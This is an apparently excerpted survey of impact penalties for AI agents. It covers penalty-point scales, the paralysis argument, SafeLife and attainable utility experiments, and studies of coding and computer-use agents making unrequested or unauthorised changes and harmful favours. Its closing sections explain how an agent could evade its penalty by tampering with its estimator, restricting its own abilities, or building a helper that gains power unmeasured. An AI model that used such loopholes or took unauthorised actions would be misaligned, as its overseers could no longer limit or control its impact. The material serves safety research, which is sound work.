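2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

The margin for low impact is at most α₄ and the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. An agent with that discount factor weights a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of its value, whereas the agents in the gridworld experiments used discount factors such as 0.996. The ranking may still work for more patient agents, but this theorem does not show that. Nayebi lists adjusting the gaps automatically as future work.

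### Penalty points

A designer can also write a scale of penalties by hand, as traffic law does. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes a planner for agents that may have to break some rules to reach an important goal. In the main example, a self-driving car crosses a small town. Where the speed limit is under 55 mph, the car may exceed it by up to 5 mph without penalty. Beyond that, it gets 1 penalty point for exceeding the limit by less than 10 mph, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph and 3 points for 20 mph or more. Rolling past a stop sign adds 2 points and ignoring a red light adds 3.

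The planner adds up the penalty points for every rule the car breaks at every step. It also adds up the travel time, and the person in charge chooses which total has strict priority. On one route, a car in emergency mode, where time has priority, takes 30 time units and gets 15 penalty points. In non-emergency mode, it takes 67 time units and gets no points, partly because it stops for a school bus.

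This scale uses several of the rules for adding harms. The 5 mph tolerance is a threshold. Points for different offences are simply added, so three mild cases of speeding count as much as running one red light. The scale also stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, so on the emergency route the car gets the same 3 points for driving at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone as it would for driving at 45 mph.

Tummala and Inclezan did not want penalty points for endangering people to be interchangeable with those for speeding. They suggested raising the penalty for failing to stop for pedestrians or a stopped school bus from 3 points to a high value such as 50, and banning any plan that incurs it. The ban is necessary because in emergency mode even 50 points would matter less than one unit of time. Where every plan harms somebody, they would replace the ban with an instruction to minimise such harm before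 considering anything else.

In tests, the emergency car stopped for pedestrians in situations where an earlier version of the planner had it drive on. This shows that the planner follows its scale, but doesn't establish that the scale is right. Tummala and Inclezan say that experts in ethics and traffic regulation should set the real values. The planner also has the pedestrians' locations, whereas a real car can only estimate the probability that someone is about to step into the road. If it were banned from taking any risk of hitting them, it could never drive.

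### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the problem with small effects extends well beyond foreseeable accidents. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. That person will affect others in turn, causing some fatal car accidents and preventing others. Over centuries, one trip may cause and prevent thousands of deaths.

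On many moral theories, the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, and doing harm is worse than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen apply such theories to a pair of magic dice that are about equally likely to save a life and to kill someone, where the roller gains a dollar either way. It seems clear that one shouldn't roll. But driving to the supermarket is a similar gamble with far more lives, so these theories imply that one should stay at home and do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it as an argument against the theories.

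The argument applies to an agent that maximises U − λh, where h is counterfactual harm. Suppose an errand is worth 1, and its unpredictable effects cause 100 units of harm and 100 of benefit. The benefit cancels the harm in U, but the penalty remains, so the total is 1 − 100λ. If the default action is to do nothing, doing nothing has no penalty, so the agent runs the errand only if λ is below 0.01. With a million units each of harm and benefit, λ would have to be below one millionth.

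One reply is that an agent isn't responsible for harm that passes through other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms dealer deciding whether to sell to a brutal dictator, knowing that a competitor will otherwise make the sale. The dealer should refuse, even though other people will use the weapons. Another reply is that the causal chain is too convoluted. In response, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms, with a button on top that somehow kills a person in the front row of an audience. Whoever presses the button has killed that person, however complicated the machinery is.

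Another objection is that the trip cannot harm people born because of it, since they would not otherwise have existed. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that these people affect others who would have existed anyway, and that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected existed only because of the trip.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, credits David O'Brien with a different reply, that the special rule against harm may cover only harm that somebody intends or uses as a means. Someone driving to the supermarket doesn't intend to cause an accident in 200 years. The post acknowledges that this rule would not stop a driver from running over one person on the way to rescue five, because that death is not intended either. The rule would suit a side-effect penalty even less, since most side effects are unintended and the penalty would miss them.

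The most useful reply for a designer concerns risk. The trip to the supermarket is as likely to help any given person in the future as to harm them, so nobody's prospects get worse. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) explores the view that there is no extra reason against doing harm when an action raises nobody's risk beforehand. As a penalty, this would be

R = Σ max(0, E[Uⱼ | default] − E[Uⱼ | plan])

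where Uⱼ is the utility of person j and the sum runs over everyone. The agent averages over the possible outcomes for each person before it looks for a loss, so unpredictable harms and benefits to that person cancel out. The penalty for the trip is then close to zero. The box with the button still gives a large penalty, because the person in the front row is certain to die.

MacAskill and Mogensen object that such a rule permits too much. They describe an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. If everybody in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, buying the ambulance improves everyone's prospects, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to buy it. The formula has a similar problem with the two treatments discussed earlier. Both raise each patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%,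 so R is zero for both, even though one kills patients who would have recovered without it.

A designer could measure counterfactual harm for effects that the agent can trace to particular people, and use changes in expected utility for the rest. This would penalise the harmful treatment without keeping the agent at home, but the designer would have to decide which effects count as traceable.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to escape paralysis by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. An agent fulfilling this duty has a strong enough reason to act despite the harm it may cause. This would defeat the purpose of a low-impact AI, since the agent would need a task as large as the future of civilisation to justify even ordinary actions.

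### Many agents with small effects

Armstrong and Levinstein do not count the impact as high when an AI's choice of breakfast for one capricious voter swings a close election, because nobody could have predicted it. Now suppose 10,000 voters get apricots, which raise each voter's chance of voting for Alice by one percentage point, so she can expect about 100 extra votes. If one AI makes all the breakfasts, it can predict this, and the impact penalty R will be large. If 10,000 AIs make one breakfast each, R is tiny for each AI, but the effect on the election is the same.

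Derek Parfit described a harsher case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the electric current applied to each of a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody perceptibly on its own.

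Shelly Kagan objected in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that if a thousand presses turn mild discomfort into agony, at least one of them must make a difference that the victim could notice. Each torturer then has some chance of making that difference, and the expected harm is enough to explain why pressing the button is wrong. If Kagan is right, a penalty doesn't need a special rule for groups, as long as it is based on expected harm rather than on harm that somebody notices.

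Suppose each of 1,000 agents takes 0.001 units from each of 1,000 people, so that each person loses 1 unit in total. If the penalty is a plain sum of the harms, each agent's penalty is 1, and the penalties add up to the whole harm. If it is a sum of squares, each agent's penalty is only 0.001, and if it ignores harms below 0.05 per person, each agent's penalty is zero. Keeping a running total of the harm to each person doesn't help if each agent counts only the harm it caused itself.

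Even a plain sum can fail when the harm does not grow steadily. If a gym's booking site crashes at 900 simultaneous requests and 1,000 assistants each send one, removing any one assistant would not prevent the crash. Each assistant's counterfactual harm is therefore zero, and so is the sum.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that a series of low-impact AIs, each deciding separately, could have a large impact together. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but cautioned that this would patch only one problem and others might remain. This indifference might stop an AI from relying on the others to complete a harmful plan, but it wouldn't limit effects that add up. In their asteroid example, two AIs aim a laser together because each is indifferent to what happens if the other is on.

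A shared record of the harm to each person would catch more of these cases, but the agents' designers would have to agree on how to divide the penalty among the agents. If each agent's penalty depends on how much it raises the total, a sum of squares penalizes the last of the 1,000 agents about 2,000 times as much as the first for the same act. Dividing the penalty equally avoids this, but then no agent can work out its own penalty until it knows what all the others will do.

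## Penalties in large environments and language-model agents

The agents in the gridworlds could keep a table with an entry for every state. In a large environment, an agent never sees most states, so a neural network has to estimate the quantities the penalty depends on.

Reachability is the hardest to estimate, because the agent would have to learn how to get from anywhere to anywhere else. Auxiliary Q-values are easier, but only for goals that a network can learn. If a goal gives every state its own random number, as in the 2019 experiments, knowing the value of one state doesn't help predict the value of a similar one. Predicting how the world would develop if the agent did nothing requires a simulator, and in a chaotic world small simulation errors soon grow large.

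Errors also affect a penalty more than a reward, because the penalty is the difference between two estimates. Suppose doing nothing is worth 100 on an auxiliary goal, and breaking a vase lowers this to 98. If each estimate can be wrong by 3, the penalty for breaking the vase could be from 0 to 8, while a harmless action could get a penalty of up to 6.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a game for testing side effects in larger worlds. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell in a grid comes to life, dies or stays the same depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Even simple patterns can develop chaotically. In SafeLife, an agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy cells. Cells in the eight squares around the agent don't change on their own, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by approaching it.

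The task might be to build grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones. The reward ignores green cells, which are the equivalent of the vases. SafeLife scores side effects by first computing how the green cells would have developed without the agent. This is the inaction baseline, and it is easy to compute here because the game is its own simulator. SafeLife then measures how far cells would have to move to turn that arrangement into the actual one. A score of 0 is perfect, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), SafeLife also runs the world for a while after the episode ends and averages over those steps, so that effects still developing are counted too.

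SafeLife can also report damage during training. Wainwright and Eckersley used these reports to change the agent's reward directly, whereas *SARL* used them to train a separate safety agent that could be reused for other tasks. Both methods depend on the game's damage reports, and similar reports are often unavailable outside a game.

### One auxiliary goal for billions of states

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife without telling the agent that green cells mattered. Training had four stages:

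1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees, which is a window of 25 by 25 cells.
2. An encoder network learns to compress each view into a single number, from which a second network tries to reconstruct the view.
3. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward, and the agent spends about a million steps learning Q-values for it.
4. The agent keeps these Q-values fixed and learns its task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

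Nobody chooses what the number represents, but similar views tend to get similar numbers, so a network can learn to predict it. In the last stage, the agent's reward for action a in state s is

r(s, a) − λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the no-op. The network estimates the value of the no-op directly, so the agent needs no simulator. There is no scale term, which means that these weights are not comparable with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds.

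The table compares this agent with one that had no penalty, on four SafeLife tasks. Both used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

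With a simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with this method in the second and third tasks, but earned less reward in all four. In the first three tasks, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the simple count was close to the hidden score. In the fourth, yellow cells appear by themselves and the simple count penalises the agent for them, which is the starting-state problem on a larger scale. That agent moved erratically and usually earned no reward.

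A penalty raised the reward in two tasks, which is surprising because Wainwright and Eckersley had expected safety to reduce performance. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suggested that the penalty might happen to guide the agent's learning. These agents could benefit from such guidance only because they were imperfectly trained.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, the penalized agent caused 52% of the side effects that an agent with no penalty did, compared with 28% in the table. Both figures come from levels the agent had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the penalty removed only about a fifth of the side effects, although with a longer encoding it did so with almost no loss of reward.

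### Where more goals and more weight failed

The second set of runs also varied λ and the number of auxiliary goals.

| Setting | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| One goal, λ = 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| One goal, λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| One goal, λ = 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| One goal, λ = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two goals, λ = 0.1 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| Four goals, λ = 0.1 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
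| Eight goals, λ = 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

The effect of λ is familiar. At 0.5 the agent gives up more than half its reward, and at 5 it stops moving.

The effect of extra goals is harder to explain. With four goals, the agent lost over two thirds of its reward and still caused almost 90% of the side effects. The penalty is an average over the goals, so adding goals should not make it much larger. Extra goals had also helped in the gridworlds. Here they seem to have been copies of the first goal, because under the paper's definitions an encoding with one number gives only one goal. If so, several networks were estimating the same Q-values, which should have made the penalty more reliable. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had no explanation and hoped that a better understanding of the learned Q-values would provide one. Until the result is explained, the success with one goal is weak evidence that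 the method will work elsewhere.

As with relative reachability, the agent can also make expensive mistakes during training.

### Penalising only the final difference

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues proposed **distance-impact penalties**, which use a measure of the distance between states, in *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022). They proved that the penalty's size depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment.

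A penalty that the agent receives at every step can have this property. Suppose each step's penalty is the change in d, the distance from the baseline. If a robot moves a box out of its way and then puts it back, d might go from 0 to 1, 3, 1 and back to 0. The penalties are 1, 2, −2 and −1, which add up to 0. If each penalty were d itself, the total would be 5. With discounting, the intermediate distances cancel only if each penalty is γ times the new distance, minus the old distance.

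This lets the agent make a temporary mess while it works. The agent can't lower the total penalty by splitting one harm into many small steps, and it receives a signal at every step, so ordinary model-free algorithms can learn from that signal.

The drawback is that the agent is not penalized for harm that is over before the episode ends. A robot could block a fire exit for an hour without penalty if it cleared the exit just before finishing. The penalty also misses damage that happens after the end, as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the episode finishes before the vase falls. SafeLife's score covers such damage by letting the world run on, but that again requires a simulator. The designer also has to choose the distance measure, which is as difficult as choosing a deviation measure. Griffin and colleagues described their penalties as scalable, but tested them in gridworlds.

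### Rewards for small code changes

A language-model agent acts by calling tools that edit files, run commands or operate websites. In one experiment described earlier, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaced auxiliary Q-values with scores from other language models. Other researchers have worked with code, where version control records every changed line and the baseline is the file before the agent edited it.

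*AiXapply* (2026) trains small models to insert a proposed edit into a file without altering anything else. When the result is wrong, the reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × patch errors − 0.35 × side effects)

Patch errors are wrong lines inside the part of the file that should change, and side effects are changed lines outside it. The penalty weight λ is 0.35 per side-effect line, which makes an unintended change worse than a failed one. But three such lines reduce the reward to zero, so the model gets no further penalty for changing three hundred. Computing the reward also requires a correct version of the file for comparison.

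*CROCODIL* (2026) uses the developer's own edit to estimate how much change a task needs. It measures an edit by D = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1) and gives the model a reward of

1 / (1 + α × D of the model / D of the developer)

With α = 1, an edit the same size as the developer's scores 0.5, and one with four times the developer's D scores 0.2. Comparing against the developer's edit deals with the omelette problem, since a large task permits a large edit. An edit that changes nothing would score highest, so the model also needs a reward for getting the code right.

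*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) combines edit distance, with a weight of 1.0, and whether the code runs correctly, with a weight of 0.1, in one reward. Failed repairs get a fixed −0.2, so a model can't do well by leaving the bug alone, provided that working repairs score higher.

All three train a model with a penalty, but the size of an edit may be a poor measure of side effects. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compared agents with human developers on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra lines were tests, and the ratio outside test files was only 1.09. On average, 89% of the agents' code changes were needed, compared with 86% of the developers'. A penalty on size would therefore mostly discourage agents from writing tests, and few developers would want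 that.

Websites don't keep such a tidy record. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that grades agents from screenshots of their work. It checks separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, because nobody can list them all beforehand. A side effect nearly always makes the agent fail on outcome, so that grade works like a constraint. It lowers the process score only in proportion to its severity, as a weighted penalty would.

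### Favours that harm somebody else

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty for harm to third parties. Two agents work in the same code repository and own different files. If one needs a change to the other's file, it has to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer stops answering, the file's owner can make the change itself, although nobody has told it to help.

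Other teams rely on the shared files but take no part in the conversation. In *trap* tasks, the obvious change breaks something for one of these teams, while a more careful change does the same job safely. For example, if one service needs a page size of 1,000, the owner can either raise the shared limit from 100, which affects everybody, or add a separate setting for that service. A favour counts as harmful if the absent team's tests fail and undoing the favour fixes them, so the measure is a simple form of counterfactual harm.

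Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of favours on trap tasks were harmful. At most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on these tasks were harmful, compared with up to 75.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

Choudhury and colleagues tried the penalty on one model, GPT-6-Luna, in 20 runs of ten trap tasks each. They changed the model's instructions and did not retrain it. Agents normally earned 10 points for each of their own tests that passed. With the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each of an absent team's tests that failed, which is a weight of λ = 1 when counted in tests.

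Two other versions had no penalty but told the agents about failures in the previous task. Raw feedback listed the failed tests and the files responsible. Causal feedback also identified the exact change that had caused each failure. The numbers of favours in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that were harmful | Harmful favours in 200 tasks | Harmless favours in 200 tasks | Tasks where the agent needing the change succeeded |
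|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Causal feedback did almost as well and allowed 31 more harmless ones, so it seems the better choice here. The penalty discouraged at least some safe help. In one task, the owner agreed that a harmless change was fine but left it for the missing reviewer to make. The overall drop in favours, from 155 to 141, could be chance, but the drop in harmful favours probably isn't.

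It is unclear how much of that fall came from the penalty itself, because the agents in the penalty version also got feedback through a record of the points they had lost and why. Raw feedback alone brought the harmful share down to nearly the same level, so the information may have mattered more than the points.

Neither method did as well as a reviewer who kept answering. In a separate comparison, favours disappeared when the reviewer kept answering, and the agent that needed the change succeeded in 93% of tasks, compared with 54% when the reviewer stopped. A rule that agents may make only the changes their own task needs also removed favours, but without a reviewer, the agent that needed the change was stuck.

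### Teaching agents what their tools do

An agent could avoid some harm if it knew what a tool call would change before making it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels: pure (it only calculates), read, write or destructive. Destructive calls, such as deleting an event, sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone. Each tool also has a list of the data it reads and writes. A program can therefore check whether an agent made a destructive call without asking, repeated a write that should happen only once, or changed something without reading it first. A task fails if the agent does any of these or changes anything outside its goal.

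Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks and changed unrelated things in 10% of the tasks. After training on correct examples, it solved 99% of the tasks, up from 53%, and one version of the trained model broke no rules.

Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the model in an online shop whose tools were new to it. They also continued training it in several ways, three of which lowered the probability of labelled mistakes.

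| Training | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct examples only | 83.7% | 24 |
| Correct examples, tool effects shown to the model | 83.9% | 19 |
| Mistakes suppressed, first method (unlikelihood) | 62.9% | 16 |
| Mistakes suppressed, second method (NPO) | 71.3% | 16 |
| Correct action preferred to the mistake (DPO) | 67.1% | 5 |

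Training on correct examples made the model more successful but less careful with unfamiliar tools. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools, rather than before doing anything irreversible. Showing it the effects helped only a little. The same thing happened with three other small models, which made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls before training and 45, 6 and 39 after.

Kovalenko and Redchych concluded that training against mistakes added nothing, because it never raised success on new tasks. The results for side effects are more mixed. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to as few as 5, but success also fell sharply, much as with a high λ. The experiment only partly tests a side-effect penalty, because most of the 19 kinds of mistake involved wasted or incorrect calls. Suppressing one of these, adding items to a list one at a time, reduced success at putting several items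 in the shopping cart from 96% to 30%.

### Studies that only measure behaviour

Most recent studies of unrequested changes measure how often they happen but don't test a penalty. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases. They also modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks and left unrequested scripts behind in up to 79% of runs on system tasks.

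*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studied how harmless requests to computer-use agents go wrong. In 17.6% of its cases, a phrase such as "keep things up to date" led the agent to turn a single job into a permanent background process. In another 9.4%, a vague request for access led to overly broad permissions.

*SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.5% of harmless coding tasks, across four agent products and five models. When the task was to move a database, all four products copied the live connection details into a file instead of referring to them indirectly. The 19.5% figure probably overstates how common unauthorised actions are in ordinary work, because *SNARE* generates scenarios designed to provoke them.

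The wording of a test can also hide the problem. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials on 500 scenarios. Some scenarios had two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. Removing that statement raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions from 0% to 17.1%.

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), avoiding a side effect uses extra fuel. Nine language models each direct two tractors bringing in corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it with no extra fuel, swerve, which usually takes 2 units, or leave the pasture, which takes 12. The instructions never mention animals, but in one version they say that the crew's morality will be scored.

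In that version, the models drove over the animal in anywhere from 0.4% of encounters (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini). All nine models avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, at least 99% of the time, so they understood the controls. Without the line about morality, every model with usable results drove over the animal in more than 84% of encounters. Even with the line about morality, adding four sentences about how the tractor works was enough to raise Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%.

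Some models killed more animals when swerving used more fuel. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit and 38.7% when it used 8, while GPT-5.6 Terra spared about 95% even at the highest fuel use. We can't infer a value of λ from these figures, because fuel hardly affected the task. The instructions based the score on crops rather than fuel, and no tractor ran out, so an agent that gave animals any weight had almost no reason to hit one. GPT-5.6 Terra killed the fewest animals and also harvested the most corn.

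Brazilek and colleagues came closest to testing a penalty when they told two models, in a control experiment, that the treatment of animals would be scored. Sonnet 5's share fell from 19% to 0.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 7.5% to 0.4%. Both models avoided the side effect almost completely once the instructions mentioned it, but a general penalty is meant to work even for side effects that nobody has mentioned.

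## Whether the penalty stays in force over time

A penalty helps only while the agent applies it as its designers intended. An agent that can edit its own code, restrict its own future actions or build other agents may be able to lower its penalty without lowering its impact.

### Goals that depend on beliefs

Strictly, a utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent values a plan at the probability-weighted average of these numbers. The task utility u fits this description, because a world with ten fewer spam messages has the same u whatever the agent expected. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that their penalty R does not. The agent calculates R from its probability estimates, so the same outcome can have a high or low penalty depending on what the agent believed beforehand.

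Suppose plan A raises the probability of a stock market crash by 10 percentage points, plan B lowers it by 10, and both have the same task utility. Each plan has R = 0.1. If the AI tosses a coin to choose between them, a crash is exactly as likely as it would have been without the AI, so R = 0. An agent with a true utility function could never prefer the toss to both plans, because the value of the toss is the average of theirs. This AI does prefer it. And if it recalculates R after the coin lands, the chosen plan has a penalty of 0.1 again, so it has a reason to toss once more. (The example is not in their paper.)

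Before the toss, the AI estimates that it would do better by rewriting itself to follow the coin's result. Armstrong and Levinstein cited Omohundro's work on the drives of advanced AI systems for the general point that an agent whose goal is not a utility function will try to change that goal. Adding a stable task utility doesn't help because, as they noted, the sum of a stable function and an unstable one is unstable.

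The later penalties for Markov decision processes are different. Once the Q-values are fixed, attainable utility preservation assigns a definite penalty to every action in every state, so the task reward and the penalty together form an ordinary reward function. That function can still reward the wrong things, as the parcel example below shows.

### Rewriting the estimator

An AI that can modify itself could also tamper with the module that estimates the probabilities. If the module always produced the same estimates for a world with the AI and a world without it, the penalty R would be zero for every plan, including taking over the world.

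Armstrong and Levinstein's partial reply was that an AI committed to low impact will want its future versions to have a low impact too. It judges the proposed rewrite by its present estimates, expects the rewritten AI to have a large impact, and so rejects the rewrite.

They did not find this fully reassuring, and the reply depends on how the designers define R. If R is whatever a particular box outputs, the AI can physically alter the box, and its present goal gives it no reason not to. The designers therefore have to define the estimate as an abstract calculation. Even then, they may leave out something that matters, such as how the AI's inputs are processed before they reach the estimator. The reply has another weakness because, as the coin example shows, the AI's present goal can favour a successor with a different goal.

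Some designs do give an agent a reason to protect its own safeguards. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to agents that reason about preserving their utility functions. The layer stops them from resisting when authorised people change their goals. Holtman proved that it works in a large set of non-hostile environments, and found that the agents have an incentive to protect its key elements. The layer is not an impact penalty, so the proof does not extend to R.

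Nayebi builds the protection into the impact penalty. One of the auxiliary utilities is 1 if the agent's five utilities and their weights are unchanged, and 0 otherwise, so the agent incurs a penalty for rewriting them or for persuading someone else to. But because the penalty is an average, the protection weakens as the designer adds other auxiliary utilities. In practice, Nayebi would also hard-code the values.

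### Today's agent and tomorrow's

An agent can keep the same formula and still disagree with its later self if the formula starts from a different situation each time. In the earlier example, an agent opens the front door on its way to the store and lets in a wind that will break a vase. It opens the door and goes out at step 1, then either closes the door or walks on at step 2. Suppose reaching the store is worth 5, closing the door takes 0.2 of effort, and the broken vase has a weighted penalty of 3. At each step, the agent compares its whole plan with doing nothing from that moment on.

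| Plan | Total as judged at step 1 | Total as judged at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door, then close it | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Open the door and leave it open | 2 | 5 |

At step 2, doing nothing would also leave the door open, so the penalty no longer covers the vase. The agent now wants to walk on, although at step 1 it wanted the door closed. At step 1, it would give up as much as 2.8 units to bind itself, for instance by programming itself to close the door whatever it prefers at step 2.

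A designer can remove this disagreement by making the agent add up the same step-by-step penalties at both times, as the agents in the gridworlds did. The agent then plans from the start to walk on, which is consistent but lets the vase break.

In *Subagents and impact measures*, a series of forum posts from 2020, Armstrong found that step-by-step penalties do not remove one kind of inconsistency over time, in which an agent would give something up to restrict its own later choices. He examined the stepwise baseline first, then found the same problem when the baseline was the starting state or inaction since the start. The cause was the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do, so the agent can change it by limiting its own abilities.

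For example, suppose a robot earns 6 for delivering a parcel to a control room. Its only auxiliary goal is to operate the controls. We set λ to 1 and ignore the scale term. The robot's attainable utility on the auxiliary goal is 5 from the corridor and 9 from inside the room. If it locks its gripper for an hour, this utility falls to 4 in either place, because it would have to wait for the gripper to unlock.

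- If the robot goes straight in, the penalty is 9 − 5 = 4, and the total is 6 − 4 = 2.
- If it locks its gripper and then goes in, the penalty is 1 for the lock and 0 for entering the room, and the total is 6 − 1 = 5.

The robot would therefore give up as much as 3 units of task utility for the lock, although it never intended to touch the controls. An hour later, the lock opens and the robot is standing at the controls with its gripper free. With the stepwise baseline, it receives no penalty, because the lock would have opened even if it had done nothing in the last step. With the inaction baseline, it would have to leave the room or lock the gripper again to avoid a penalty.

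Armstrong noticed that this inconsistency depends partly on how we describe the situation. If the state includes the lock, the robot has an ordinary reward function and never disagrees with its later self. But it still prefers states in which some of its actions don't work, so the loophole remains.

### Power held by a helper

An agent can exploit this loophole further by building a second agent. The penalty is based on what the first agent can do, so it may not include the second agent's power.

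Armstrong's first example, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), is a robot that earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Special squares along the corridor permanently give a robot the power to teleport, which the designers don't want it to have. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. Moving towards or away from a special square changes the robot's attainable utility and incurs a penalty, so the robot zigzags down the corridor, staying two moves from the nearest special square.

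If parts are lying nearby, the robot can build a helper instead. While building, the robot stays two moves from a special square and could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so the penalty is zero. The robot then does nothing forever. The helper walks to the square, gains the power to teleport, and goes straight to the blue button. This plan is worthwhile if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

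The general problem is that the penalty limits one quantity while the designers care about another. Let v(π, ρ) be the value of an auxiliary goal when the agent follows policy π and the helper follows policy ρ, and let σ(π) be the helper's programmed response to π. The penalty uses

max over π of v(π, σ(π))

whereas the power of the pair is

max over π and ρ of v(π, ρ)

The agent and its helper together can always achieve at least as much as the agent could alone. Suppose the agent could achieve 5 on the auxiliary goal alone, and the pair could achieve 9. If the agent programs the helper to hold the result to exactly 5 whenever the agent pursues that goal, and to act freely otherwise, the measured change is 0 instead of 4. The lock on the gripper works the same way without a second machine.

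How much of the penalty survives depends on the baseline and on which changes count. The table follows Armstrong's analysis for an agent that has built a helper.

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction | Inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Helper evades it | Penalty holds |
| Losses in what the agent can do | Helper evades it | Penalty holds |
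| Gains in what the agent can do | Helper evades it | Helper mostly evades it |

With the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, so only building the helper can incur one. The agent can avoid that penalty too by programming the helper to stay still for its first two turns, so that a comparison one step ahead shows no difference. Longer inaction rollouts help only if the helper can't tell the simulated future from the real one. If the rollouts follow the agent's actual future policy, the two futures match and the agent is in effect back under the inaction baseline.

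With the inaction baseline, relative reachability still counts the loss when a helper smashes a vase, because the agent can no longer reach any state with that vase intact. Penalties are weaker against gains in power, since the helper can become powerful as long as the agent's own attainable utility stays level. The penalty still stops the agent and helper from actually carrying out the auxiliary goal beyond the baseline level, but it no longer limits their power to do so.

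This is awkward for attainable utility preservation, which counts gains mainly to stop an agent from escaping control. Armstrong thought helpers undermined the spirit of attainable utility preservation much more than that of relative reachability, which is meant to prevent losses.

The only support for this is reasoning and small examples that Armstrong built by hand. With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to balance all of them, and the agent might lack the parts or time to build it. A box-moving robot is unlikely to build one. An agent that can write and run software could create a helper much more easily, and Armstrong expected a superintelligent agent to find a way.

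### Attempts at repair

According to *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Turner replied to the post that keeping the formal measure of power in line with the agent's real power was "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Turner also promised partial solutions.

The main change was to replace the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalise any increase in how well the agent could do it. A helper is only worth building if it improves the agent's prospects on the task, so the measure should register any such helper. If the agent could expect to score 10 on the task without a helper and 100 with one, the increase is 90, whatever happens to its other abilities.

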